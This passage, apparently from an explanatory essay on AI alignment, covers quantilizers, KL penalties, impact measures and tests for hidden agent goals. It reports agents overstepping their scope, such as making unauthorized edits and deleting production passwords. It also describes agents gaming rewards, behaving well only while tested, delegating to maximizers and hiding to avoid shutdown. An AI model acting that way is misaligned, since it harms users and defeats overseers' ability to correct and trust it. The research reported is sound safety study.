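where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If both variances are 1, a gap of 3 between the means produces the same answer about 98% of the time, but a gap of 0.1 does so only about 53% of the time. The strength of W therefore does matter for an agent whose choices are noisy. A faint preference would still have an effect over thousands of choices, but it wouldn't dictate each one.

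Whether these preferences amount to goals is less clear. A model with no preference still has to answer A or B. Combining the answers from both orders corrects for position, but it can make a position effect look like indifference. Mazeika and colleagues argue that coherence on this scale goes beyond parroting, partly because it increases with model size. But larger models are also better at reproducing consistent patterns in their training data, including which outcomes people tend to prefer. A model might rank states of the world as it ranks cities by population, without using the ranking to decide what to do.

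The clinic's agent would have a second goal only if such a ranking affected what it did with the bookings. If so, developers might be able to replace the ranking. Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's utilities to match those of a citizen assembly, and found that the change reduced political bias and carried over to new situations.

A second goal might also appear in the middle of a task. BioBlue, a set of tests that Roland Pihlakas and colleagues published in March 2025, gave language models simple simulated tasks based on biology and economics. In some, the model had to keep a quantity within a range, as a body does with its temperature. Models often did well at first, then ignored the target and kept increasing a single quantity. At the clinic, an agent told to keep 20 to 30 patients on a waiting list might do so for weeks, then start adding as many as it could.

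This resembles a hidden maximizer, but the model might instead be copying its own recent outputs. After adding patients several times in a row, it might continue the pattern without preferring a longer list. A tester could tell these explanations apart by giving the model a history in which the list had been shrinking. A copying model would keep shortening the list, while a maximizer would start lengthening it.

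GreaterWrong lists two later pieces by Pihlakas, a June 2025 plan for probing this runaway optimization from the outside and a December 2025 research agenda. The agenda proposes training AIs with concave utility functions, which value each additional unit less than the one before and so would encourage an agent with several goals to balance them. Diminishing returns alone wouldn't help if the agent chose among the permitted acts by a single quantity, since 300,000 records would still be worth more than 2,000. The function would have to turn downward at some point, so that more records became worse than fewer.

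### How to test for a hidden second goal

The clinic's agent might do T to maximize value, collect records or gain influence over other clinics, and seeing it do T doesn't show which. A tester has to change T, while keeping it permitted, so that these explanations predict different choices.

| Version of T | If it maximizes value | If it wants records | If it wants influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | T | T | T |
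| No access to patient records | T | R or S | T |
| Value reduced to 70 | S | T | T |
| Value reduced to 70, records shared, other clinics keep control | S | T | any of the three |

The tester should also reorder the options, because list order alone can determine what a language model does. Three acts have six possible orders. An agent that picked at random would choose the same act in all six only once in 243 tests, on average, while an agent that always took the first option would choose each act twice. So if the agent does T in all six orders, something about T attracts it.

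Improving an option can then show how the agent weighs W against value. The tester starts as in the small-improvement test but keeps increasing the bonus, raising S's value from 75 to, say, 80, then 100, then 150. A value maximizer switches to S once S's value passes 100. An agent that trades records against value switches at some other point, which reveals its rate of exchange. An agent that uses only W to choose among permitted acts never switches, however good S becomes, though it would switch at once if S came with 300,001 records.

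Consistency across settings provides further evidence. An agent with a preference for records should also favour the option with more records when it manages a school's timetable or a hotel's reservations. If its choices form few cycles and follow the same quantity in all three settings, a second goal explains them better than list order does. Testers need to repeat each choice because a noisy model's choices can be inconsistent by chance.

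Failing to find a second goal is weaker evidence. If an agent passes 300 independent trials without once choosing the option with more records over a better one, the tester can be about 95% confident that it would do so in fewer than 1% of similar cases. That confidence doesn't extend to cases unlike those in the trials. An agent that had never had the chance to read 300,000 records might behave differently if given that chance.

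A capable agent might also recognize the tests, and could then do R during them and T afterwards, much as a siren world passes inspection. Testers can make this harder by also examining the agent's ordinary work, where nothing indicates that anyone is comparing its choices.

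## Choosing at random from the permitted set

A random draw could prevent a hidden second goal from affecting which permitted act an agent does. If the roll of a fair die outside the agent determined whether it did R, S or T, an agent that wanted patient records would do T no more often than one that didn't. The simplest version is a *uniform draw*, which gives each permitted act the same chance, here 1/3.

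That chance depends on how someone counts the acts. The agent could carry out T with any one or more of the region's other clinics, and even ten clinics allow 1,023 combinations. If the list of permitted acts contains 1,000 versions of T and one each of R and S, the draw has a 1000/1002, or 99.8%, chance of producing some version of T. An agent that writes its own list could exploit this by describing the act it wants in many slightly different ways.

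### Why a random act might be harmless

The argument for choosing at random is that harmful plans tend to be rare, as Armstrong thinks siren worlds are. A search for the highest score may find the one plan in a million that scores well for a bad reason, but a random draw probably won't.

The argument fails if harmful ways of reaching the goal are common. Armstrong's paperclip agent can press its button after doing almost anything else, including many things nobody would want. Large plans also have more parts than small ones, so they come in more versions, as T does. A uniform draw over complete plans could therefore favour the large ones. A designer could weight the draw towards safer acts, but would then need a way to score safety.

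Errors in the score cause further problems. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a score as true value plus an error, and examine what happens if an agent accepts only acts that score above a threshold. They note that this could describe a satisficer that picks at random from the acceptable acts. The result depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, which is how quickly larger errors become rarer. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, the probability of an extreme error shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

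Suppose the errors are independent of true value and have a much heavier tail than true value does. As the threshold rises, nearly every act that passes does so because of a huge error, and the average true value of the accepted acts falls back to the average for all acts. If the errors instead have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, raising the threshold keeps improving the result. A director who raised the clinic's threshold from 50 to 90 might therefore get better acts, or only acts whose value the agent had badly overestimated.

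### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that starts with a base distribution of actions people ordinarily take, ranks them by expected value, and chooses at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. MIRI's *New paper*, a summary of her work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer.

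The quantilizer ranks the acts from best to worst and works down the list, adding up each act's base frequency γ(a), until the total reaches q. It drops everything below that point and divides the remaining frequencies by q so that they add up to 1. If an act straddles the cutoff, only the part of its frequency above the cutoff counts.

At the clinic, the constraint removes the threats (L), and the remaining frequencies add up to 0.971. Dividing by that total gives 0.206 for N, 0.618 for R, 0.175 for S and 0.00103 for T. The threshold of 50 is unnecessary because N ranks last and drops out unless q is above 0.794. At q = 0.1, T fills 0.00103 of the available 0.1 and S fills the rest. T's chance is therefore 0.00103/0.1, or about 1%.

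| q | N | R | S | T | Expected value | Expected footprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.6% | 61.8% | 17.5% | 0.1% | 50.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64.8% | 35.0% | 0.2% | 65.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 75.3 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 89.7% | 10.3% | 77.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 90 |

With q = 1 the agent imitates ordinary managers, and as q shrinks it becomes a maximizer. Most of the benefit comes from the first reductions in q. Reducing q from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 2.3 points of expected value but makes T ten times as likely. At q = 0.001, T is certain because it makes up slightly more than the top thousandth of the distribution.

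A satisficer can also be a quantilizer. If the agent chose at random among R, S and T, weighting each by how often people do it, it would behave exactly like a quantilizer with q = 0.794 and would have a 0.13% chance of doing T.

Splitting T into 1,000 versions makes no difference as long as the versions' frequencies add up to T's. The counting problem returns if the base distribution is uniform. Turner and Tadepalli include quantilizers with a uniform base among their retargetable decision procedures, so their result about steps that keep more outcomes within reach also applies to these agents.

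### The limit on hidden costs

Writing Q(a) for the probability that the quantilizer does a, the definition guarantees that

Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q.

No act becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. Now let h(a) be a cost of act a that the ranking leaves out, such as harm to patients at other clinics. If h is never negative, multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all the acts gives

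Σ Q(a)h(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a)h(a).

The left side is the agent's expected hidden cost, and the sum on the right is the expected hidden cost of following the base distribution. According to MIRI's summary, the expected cost of a 0.1-quantilizer is at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and the cost of a 0.01-quantilizer is at most 100 times. If T had a hidden cost of 1,000 and the other acts had none, ordinary managers would incur 1.03 on average and the agent 10.3 at q = 0.1, which is exactly the limit.

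The designer doesn't need to know what the hidden harm is. A maximizer offers no comparable guarantee, because the one act it chooses might cause all of the harm, even if people almost never choose that act.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee has a higher expected value. The guarantee is that expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, whatever the non-negative costs are. It would fail if a rule gave some act a probability above γ(a)/q and that act alone had a cost, so each act's probability is capped at γ(a)/q. A quantilizer maximizes expected value within these caps by giving the highest-valued act as much probability as its cap allows, then the next highest, until the probabilities add up to 1.

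The rule could also exclude the top of the distribution, where extreme acts tend to be. Excluding the top 1% would remove T. But a designer who knows nothing about the hidden harms has no reason to expect them at the top, and would lose value by excluding it. A designer who thinks the score becomes much less reliable near the top has a better reason to exclude it. With the top excluded, the rule would be odd in the same way as a ceiling on value.

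The guarantee also requires that hidden effects never be good. Suppose people do one ordinary act 5% of the time that causes 1,000 points of hidden harm, and another 5% of the time that causes 1,000 points of hidden good, so the effects cancel out on average. If the harmful act falls in the top tenth of the ranking and the beneficial one doesn't, a 0.1-quantilizer does the harmful act half the time and never does the beneficial one. Its expected hidden harm is 500 points, compared with a net of zero for the people it learned from. According to MIRI, quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary acts tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

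Quantilizers have an advantage over plain satisficers, which may hand their work over to a maximizer. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will avoid this if delegating to a maximizer is very unlikely under its base distribution. The protection depends on how rare such delegation is. If people handed over a job this way once in 10,000 cases, a 0.01-quantilizer could still do it as often as once in 100.

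### Where the base distribution comes from

A quantilizer can amplify people's bad habits. In the clinic's original table, managers threaten patients 2.9% of the time, and threats rank second in value. Without the constraint, a 0.1-quantilizer would make threats 29% of the time. This is within the limit of 1/q, or ten times the managers' rate, but ten times a tolerable amount of harm may be intolerable.

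Removing acts from the permission set makes every remaining act more likely, because their probabilities are rescaled. If the director also applied the threshold of 50 before the draw, N would be removed and T's chance at q = 0.1 would rise from 1.0% to 1.3%. If the records showed that nobody ever does T, its chance would be zero at any q. A base distribution can therefore work like an unwritten constraint, but it also excludes useful acts that nobody has tried.

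Few clinics have records detailed enough to supply the frequencies. A designer could instead draw many suggestions from a language model that imitates people, score them, and pick at random from the top fraction. A simpler method is to take the highest-scoring of N suggestions. An act can't be chosen unless it appears among the N, so its chance is at most N × γ(a), much like the quantilizer's limit with N in place of 1/q. At the clinic, T would be chosen 1.0% of the time with 10 suggestions, 9.8% with 100 and 64% with 1,000.

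The language model may be a poor guide to ordinary behaviour because it has learned from fiction as well as from records of real work. It may suggest actions that managers take only in novels. LessWrong's entry *Quantilization*, last edited in December 2024, still describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Repeated choices

A small chance of T adds up over many decisions. If the agent makes 100 independent choices at q = 0.1, the probability that it does T at least once is about 64%. For managers who followed the base distribution, that probability would be about 10%.

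If hidden harm adds up from one choice to the next, the agent's total stays within 1/q times the total for ordinary managers. The guarantee is much weaker if the harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose managers sign a data-sharing agreement with another clinic in 5% of weeks, and that signing one ranks in the top 5% of a week's options. A 0.1-quantilizer would sign one in half of all weeks. No single agreement does any harm, but ten in a row would give the agent control of the region. The probability of signing ten in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion for a manager and about 1 in 1,000 for the agent, which is ten billion times as high.

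Harm can also depend on a pattern that no single choice reveals. Suppose a trading program buys or sells one share each minute, while another computer records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, then runs the resulting file as software. An ordinary trader makes each of these trades half the time, but a particular sequence of them could write and launch a dangerous program.

Applying q once, to the agent's whole plan, restores the original limit, but the agent can then improve very little on what people already do. If a q of 0.1 is spread evenly over 100 choices, each choice has a q of about 0.977, and the clinic's agent would behave almost exactly like an ordinary manager. The agent would also have to rank complete plans, and there may be far too many to examine.

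### Experiments with quantilizers

Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, tested quantilization on three computer games in which the reward differed from what the designer wanted. In Mountain Car, the aim was to reach a finish line quickly, but the reward was for being far to the right. In Hopper, the aim was for a simulated robot to travel forward without falling, but the reward was for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the aim was to get a high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers, but the reward was the game's score, which a player can raise by trapping the ball.

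The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-rewarded fraction of recorded human games. Carey compared them with agents that imitated all the recordings and with agents trained to maximize the reward. The maximizers all gamed the reward. One car stayed on the right-hand hill, and the robot leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers achieved more of what the designer wanted than the maximizers did in all three games.

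The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer clearly beat imitation in Hopper, where Carey had 3,835 recordings. Larger values of q did not substantially improve the result there, and in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The abstract's claim that quantilization outperforms the baselines is therefore too broad. Pinball was the only game in which the theory offered a guarantee, since using the trick can only count against a player. Lack of data may have contributed to the poor result, because the top 1% of 380 recordings is about four games.

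Carey also worked out that, in theory, either maximizing or imitating gives a better guarantee than a quantilizer if hidden effects can be very good but only moderately bad. If they can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation gives any guarantee.

### Penalties for diverging from a reference policy

Developers of language models commonly use a softer limit. They train a model to earn more reward but penalize it for departing from a *reference policy*, usually the model as it was before this stage of training. The standard measure of departure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For an agent that does act a with probability π(a), it is

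KL(π‖γ) = Σ π(a) × log(π(a)/γ(a)).

The divergence is zero if the agent matches the reference policy, and large if it often does things that the reference policy almost never does. An agent that maximizes expected value minus β times the divergence multiplies each act's base frequency by e^(V(a)/β), then rescales so the frequencies sum to 1. Korbak and Perez (2022) show in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this amounts to Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They argue that without the penalty, training collapses the model into a degenerate distribution, which at the clinic would mean doing T every time.

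| β | N | R | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0% | 61.4% | 36.8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 42.3% | 53.8% | 3.9% |
| 5 | under 0.1% | 8.6% | 48.8% | 42.6% |

This agent's choice depends on how far apart the acts' estimated values are, not just on how they rank, so a single large overestimate can overwhelm the penalty. If the agent came to estimate T's value at 200 instead of 100, its chance of doing T would rise from 3.9% to 99.9% with a penalty of β = 10. A 0.1-quantilizer, which uses only the ranking, would still do T 1% of the time.

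#### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, yet achieve no more true value than it does. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time, but on very rare occasions it does something that is mistakenly given an enormous reward.

For example, suppose the chance that the reference policy earns a reward above x is 1/x³. An agent that raises its chance of earning more than 1,000 to 1% adds at least about 10 to its average reward, with a divergence from the reference policy of about 0.15. Raising its chance of earning more than 100,000 to 0.01% adds at least as much, with a divergence of only about 0.002. The reward grows faster than the penalty for rare acts, so the agent can always get the same average gain with less divergence by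 aiming for larger and rarer errors.

The penalty works if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. To find out which case is realistic, Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models, programs trained to predict how people would rate an answer. They scored 30,000 random strings of text with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a language model. Most of the rewards looked light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text with unusually high rewards and found nothing that would make the rare-act strategy worthwhile.

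This suggests that the errors have light tails, but it doesn't establish that they are independent of an answer's true quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real systems violate independence. For example, a reward model might score excellent and terrible answers accurately but make large errors on mediocre ones. The highest scores may then go to mediocre answers, even though the errors have light tails.

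#### Imitations of trusted people

The reference policy may also be a flawed copy of the people it represents. Suppose the director would never do T, but a model that imitates her gives T a 0.1% chance because nothing in the records rules it out. An agent that copied the model exactly would have zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the director. A quantilizer using this model would have the same weakness, because its limit is also relative to the model's frequencies, not hers.

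Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show that the gap can be serious in new situations. They study an ideal imitator that weighs every computer program that might be producing a person's behaviour, favouring shorter ones. One of these programs behaves just like the person until a certain new event occurs, then maximizes the reward. Until that event, it makes the same predictions as a program that always behaves like the person, so past behaviour is no evidence against it.

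If the extra instructions take 20 bits, this program's weight in the imitator must be at least about a millionth of the ordinary program's. An agent can then follow the program while diverging from the imitator by roughly 20 bits over its whole life. At the clinic, it might behave normally until a neighbouring clinic first closed, then start taking over bookings. A stricter limit on lifetime divergence would prevent this, but also much useful behaviour.

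More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened becomes more complex, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare this to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proofs concern an ideal imitator that nobody could build, so the researchers also trained a language model with a penalty for diverging from Mixtral 8x7B. They found that Mixtral tended not to rule out simple behaviours and that the trained model exploited this. They call the result bad, though not catastrophic. To fix the problem, they suggest an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, so that the rule becomes "Don't do anything I *mightn't* do". They had no practical version to test when they published the proposal.

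*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) presents a later method that also relies on caution about uncertain predictions. Direct Preference Optimization trains a language model on people's choices between answers, without a separate reward model. The paper's method uses several models and weights each answer by the lowest adjusted probability that any of them gives it. If one model gives an answer a probability near zero, the combined system will almost never produce it.

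To draw an answer, the system takes suggestions from one model and randomly rejects those to which the others assign a lower probability. This is quick when the models agree. If their shared weights add up to 0.5, about 9 suggestions are enough for a 99% chance of an answer, but if the weights add up to 0.01, the system needs about 460 for the same chance. A designer could treat a long run of rejections as a signal to ask a person. However, if all the models learned the same mistake about T, this process would not filter it out.

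### Training an agent to choose at random

An agent can also learn to randomize. Elliott Thornley and colleagues want agents that don't try to influence when people shut them down. They train an agent to choose at random between shorter and longer runs of a task, while doing the task well in either case. The agent gets less reward each time it repeats a run length within a series of runs.

Suppose that a run earns a reward of 1 at first and that each repeat of the same length cuts the reward by 10%. Over ten runs, an agent that always chose the longer run would earn 6.5. An agent that tossed a coin each time would earn about 8.0 on average, and one that strictly alternated would earn 8.2. So the training encourages random choice only if the agent can't remember its earlier runs.

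The same method could train the clinic's agent to divide its choices between R and S. Because nobody would have set the probabilities directly, the director would have to measure how often the agent chose each option and check whether those frequencies stayed the same in new situations.

### Unpredictable acts and unpredictable distributions

The director can know the probability of each act a quantilizer might choose, even though she can't predict which it will choose next. If she knows that T has a 1% chance, she can decide whether to accept that risk and prepare for it, for instance by requiring her signature on any agreement with another clinic. An outsider who can't predict the act also gains less by trying to steer it. If the probabilities are unknown or can change without warning, the director can't tell how much risk she is taking.

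Overseers can detect a change in the distribution if they record many draws. Suppose T's chance should be 1% but might have risen to 10%. In 100 recorded draws, the probability that T comes up five or more times is about 0.3% if its chance is still 1%, and about 98% if it has risen to 10%. The director shouldn't let the agent carry out T five times to learn this. The agent can record each draw and wait for approval before it acts, or make the draws in a simulation.

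Randomness also affects who has to answer for an act. If the agent does T, the director can't find a reason why it did T this time and S the time before. She can ask why T had any chance at all, and whoever chose q and the base distribution has to answer. A designer who set q at 0.01 accepted about a one-in-ten chance of T each time, and can't blame the result on bad luck. In a trained agent, it is harder to explain why T had a chance, because the probabilities come from a neural network.

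A dishonest operator who wanted T could run a 0.1-quantilizer 100 times, with a 64% chance of getting T at least once, then report only that result and use the draw as an excuse. To prevent this, an auditor could require the operator to commit in advance to a *seed*, the number from which a program generates its random draws. With the same seed and inputs, the auditor could later repeat the draw and check that it produced T. The seed would have to stay secret until the agent had acted, because anyone who knew it could predict the act.

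## Whether low impact needs a preference of its own

The clinic's agent sometimes did the small act, R, for reasons unrelated to its size, such as the order of a list or the habits of clinic managers. Stuart Armstrong used his paperclip agent to argue that designers shouldn't count on this and should build low impact in. The argument has two premises:

1. A permission rule separates permitted acts from forbidden ones but doesn't rank the permitted acts by footprint.
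2. The usual ways of choosing among permitted acts, such as taking the first, the best, a random one or the one that best serves a second goal, don't depend on footprint either.

If both are true, an agent will reliably prefer small acts only if someone gives it a rule that favours them.

The second premise is easier to dispute. Of R, S and T, the act with the least impact also takes a manager the least work and is the one managers choose most often. If low-impact acts are usually easy and ordinary, or if morality already favours them, a separate preference for low impact might be redundant.

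### Side effects that morality already counts

A good moral theory includes side effects in an act's value. If T's 100 points already cover everything that happens to the other clinics, subtracting points for its footprint counts the same effects twice. It also penalizes good effects, since that footprint includes the appointments that patients elsewhere no longer miss.

This objection works for an agent that knows the right theory, estimates values perfectly and always chooses the best act. But the clinic's rule permits any act worth at least 50 that threatens nobody. Suppose T did 45 more points of harm to the other clinics. Its value would fall to 55, it would still be permitted, and a selector that ignores value would be just as likely to choose it.

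An agent that does maximize value may have the wrong values. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes goal-setting as a repeated game in which designers specify a goal, watch what the agent does and then correct the goal. If a factory robot breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its goal, correcting the goal won't repair the equipment. Similarly, a clinic that starts with reminders can try something larger next year, but if it starts with T, the other clinics may have dismissed their booking staff by then.

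A preference for small footprints can therefore come from uncertainty, without any belief that change is bad in itself. Suppose the director thinks each point of footprint brings on average 0.3 points of harm that the agent's theory has missed. T then drops to 73 and S to 73.5, so S is slightly better. If she expected the missed effects to be good as often as bad, and equally easy to reverse, she would have no reason to subtract anything.

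Designers would find it hard to list the bad effects and forbid them instead. Arbital's *Low impact*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, explains that deciding which changes are bad depends on the details of human values, and that a list may omit things the AI only later becomes able to affect. The hope is that "have fewer side effects" is a simpler idea that an AI could learn with a manageable amount of training, though nobody has yet found a short, exact definition of it.

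### Easy acts with large effects

Saving effort might also be enough to keep acts small, because large changes usually take more work. A comment below Armstrong's post *Defining a limited satisficer* imagines an agent that controls the light in a room. It would adjust the curtains long before it considered launching a satellite to block the sun. The comment suggests a rule for such agents:

minimize n(x) subject to u(x) > u₀,

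where u(x) is how good option x is, u₀ is the threshold, and n(x) combines effort with harm to outsiders. This already adds a second preference, because effort alone might not be enough. Another comment points out that people tacitly assume that disturbing the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips takes about as much work as making ten paperclips and killing everyone, the agent may do whichever its search finds first. Armstrong agrees, and says this is why he wants to penalize the disruption directly.

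Delegation lets an agent have a large effect with little effort. GreaterWrong describes an advanced intelligence that gets lazy and builds a second AI to do its work. Offering patients other times might take the clinic's agent three hours of changes to the booking software, while telling a second agent to sign up the region's other clinics would take a minute. An agent that only wanted to save its own effort would choose to sign up the other clinics.

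A designer could count the helper's effort too, but some large changes take little effort from anyone. For example, a short contract can transfer control of a clinic's bookings. To distinguish a preference for low impact from a preference for saving effort, Armstrong suggests giving the agent imaginary destructive powers that take no effort to use and seeing whether it would use them. An agent that held back only to save effort would then have no reason to hold back.

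### Whether trained agents inherit human restraint

Language models learn from records of what people say and do, and people who want fewer missed appointments usually send reminders. An agent that imitated them might have an ordinary level of impact without a separate preference for low impact. Several 2026 studies measure how often agents do more than a user asked for.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. A program compared every change the agent made with a list of changes the user had authorized. In 15.2% of the 2,211 runs, the agent made at least one unauthorized change, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked it to reply to a customer. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus.

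Much of this came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward an email when two emails matched the description. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but acted without asking 38.8% of the time. Among successful runs on the other tasks, 4.1% included an unauthorized change, which is the better estimate of how often agents do the job and then something extra.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four products that let a language model run commands on a user's computer. In one scenario, the user asks the product to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish and the only copy of a set of production passwords. Three of the four products deleted the passwords. The table shows how often each combination of product and model did something out of scope across 500 scenarios.

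| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

OpenHands tends to ask before continuing, while the other three are more permissive. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped about 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Since the model was the same, its training can't explain the difference.

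Stating the limits also reduced overstepping. In 76 paired scenarios with Claude Code, the three models overstepped 0% to 3.9% of the time when the prompt described what the user had agreed to, and 15.8% to 21.1% when it didn't. The effect was smaller when the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios, falling from 17.1 to 2.6 percentage points for GLM-4.6. The rates may be somewhat too high, because human reviewers who checked a sample of 50 runs rejected about a quarter of the violations that the automatic check reported. All the rejected violations were in one type of scenario.

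Agents don't always obey stated limits. *ScopeBench* (2026) tested models on 30 tasks that set explicit boundaries but put the models under pressure to reach a goal. Automatic checks found violations in 4.4% to 32.2% of runs, depending on the model, and adding a judge that read the whole run raised the range to 13.3% to 65.6%. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) tested whether agents in simulated environments would keep acting without an intelligible goal. GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of its responses when the context suggested a next step, but in only 28.9% when the context left a choice unresolved.

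None of these results compares agents with people doing the same tasks, so they don't show that agents overstep more than people do. Many of the scenarios were designed to tempt an agent, and most of the tests count unauthorized acts without measuring their size, so a stray comment on a ticket counts as much as a message to the wrong customer. The objection is partly right, since most agents stayed within bounds most of the time. But how often they did so depended heavily on whether someone had stated the limits or made the agent ask, which fits Armstrong's view that designers have to add restraint.

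### Comparing the world with and without the agent

An agent can prefer small footprints only if it has some way to measure them. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the utility function

U = u − μD,

where u is its success at the task, D is a penalty for its impact, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u, because otherwise an AI could make up for any penalty with enough success. At a weight of 1, S beats T by 70 to 10, as before, but if the agent could do T in ten regions, with ten times the value and ten times the footprint, the larger plan would score 100.

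The penalty compares predictions for a world in which the AI is on with predictions for a world in which nobody ever managed to turn it on. To give the second case a real probability, the signal that starts the AI could pass through an unstable gas with a tiny chance of blocking it.

Every act moves some atoms, so Armstrong and Levinstein group together worlds that match on a long list of varied features, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Each group is a cell, w. One version of the penalty is the largest change in any cell's probability:

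D = max over w of |Pr(w | on) − Pr(w | off)|.

Suppose the only feature is whether a single agent runs all the region's bookings. If the probability of this is 2% without the clinic's agent and 95% if that agent does T, then D is 0.93.

With more features, this formula can miss large changes. Twenty independent yes-or-no features, each with even odds, produce about a million cells, each with a probability of about one in a million. An agent that took complete control of one feature would double the probability of half the cells and reduce the rest to zero, so D would be only about 0.000001. Adding up the sizes of all the changes and halving the total would give 0.5. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that softer versions of the formula could work. The aim of using billions of features is to make it hard for an AI to gain power without disturbing some of them.

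Another difficulty is that a trivial choice can have large effects by chance. An AI that serves a capricious voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast may change the result of a very close election. Armstrong and Levinstein don't want to count this as a large impact, so they consider only changes that someone could predict in advance. But such a rule might let an agent release poison as long as it didn't know who would be hurt, a concern raised on Arbital.

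The penalty must also allow the result people want. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest, among other options, comparing only worlds in which the task succeeds. For the clinic, success might be the director announcing after a year that missed appointments had fallen. The agent would then compare a world in which it was on and she made the announcement with one in which it was off and she made it anyway. This is safe only if the announcement is reasonably likely without the agent.

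Exempting everything that follows from success would exempt too much. In Arbital's example of an AI that paints cars pink, the exemption should cover people noticing that their cars are pink, but not paint made of tiny self-replicating machines. A designer who separates these consequences by asking which are acceptable must again list bad effects.

### Counting lost and gained abilities

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure impact by how many situations an act puts out of reach. The *reachability* of state y from state x is 1 if the agent can get there in any number of steps and 0 if it can't. A discounted version is γᵏ, where k is the number of steps the journey takes and γ is slightly below 1, so slower journeys count for less. For an agent in state s that could have been in a baseline state b, the penalty is

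d(s, b) = average over all states y of max(reach(b, y) − reach(s, y), 0).

This *relative reachability* measure improves on a simpler one that only checks whether the agent can get back to the baseline. Once the agent has broken one vase, it can't get back, so the simpler measure adds no penalty for breaking the next ninety-nine.

Relative reachability still gives large changes little extra weight in some cases. Suppose ten other clinics can each keep or hand over their bookings, and no handover can be reversed. The first handover rules out half of the 1,024 possible arrangements, for a penalty of 0.5, while the tenth adds only about 0.001. If every clinic could cancel its handover at any time, the undiscounted penalty would be zero even if all ten handed over their bookings. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight than others, which could reduce the problem of later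 handovers adding so little.

Turner and colleagues measure changes in what the agent could achieve. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary goals that nobody has asked the agent to pursue. Qᵢ(a) is the most reward that the agent could expect for auxiliary goal i if it did a and then pursued that goal. The penalty adds up how far each of these differs from its value if the agent did nothing for a step:

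penalty(a) = Σ |Qᵢ(a) − Qᵢ(nothing)|.

The agent then maximizes

reward(a) − λ × penalty(a) / scale,

where the scale is usually the sum of the Qᵢ(nothing), and λ sets how cautious the agent is.

Suppose the clinic's agent has three auxiliary goals: filling afternoon appointments, collecting patient records and shortening telephone queues. After doing nothing, it could achieve 10 on each, so the scale is 30. After sending reminders, it could achieve 11, 10 and 9, for a penalty of 2, or 0.07 after scaling. After doing T, it could achieve 40, 60 and 15, for a penalty of 85, or 2.8 after scaling.

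In this example, T is penalized because it makes the agent more capable. Relative reachability penalizes only losses, so it would not count these gains. Turner and colleagues penalize gains partly so that people can still switch the agent off. An agent that expects a shutdown could achieve more by hiding, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage hiding. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hinder useful changes.

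### Choosing the baseline

All these measures need a *baseline*, a state of the world to compare the agent's effects against. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a *gridworld*, a small computer game in which an agent moves from square to square. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a person who will eat it. With the starting state as the baseline, agents penalized by relative reachability or attainable utility took the sushi off the belt. They scored 0 on a scale where 1 was the best possible behaviour, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8. At the clinic, an agent penalized for departures from the starting state might try to stop two other clinics from merging their bookings.

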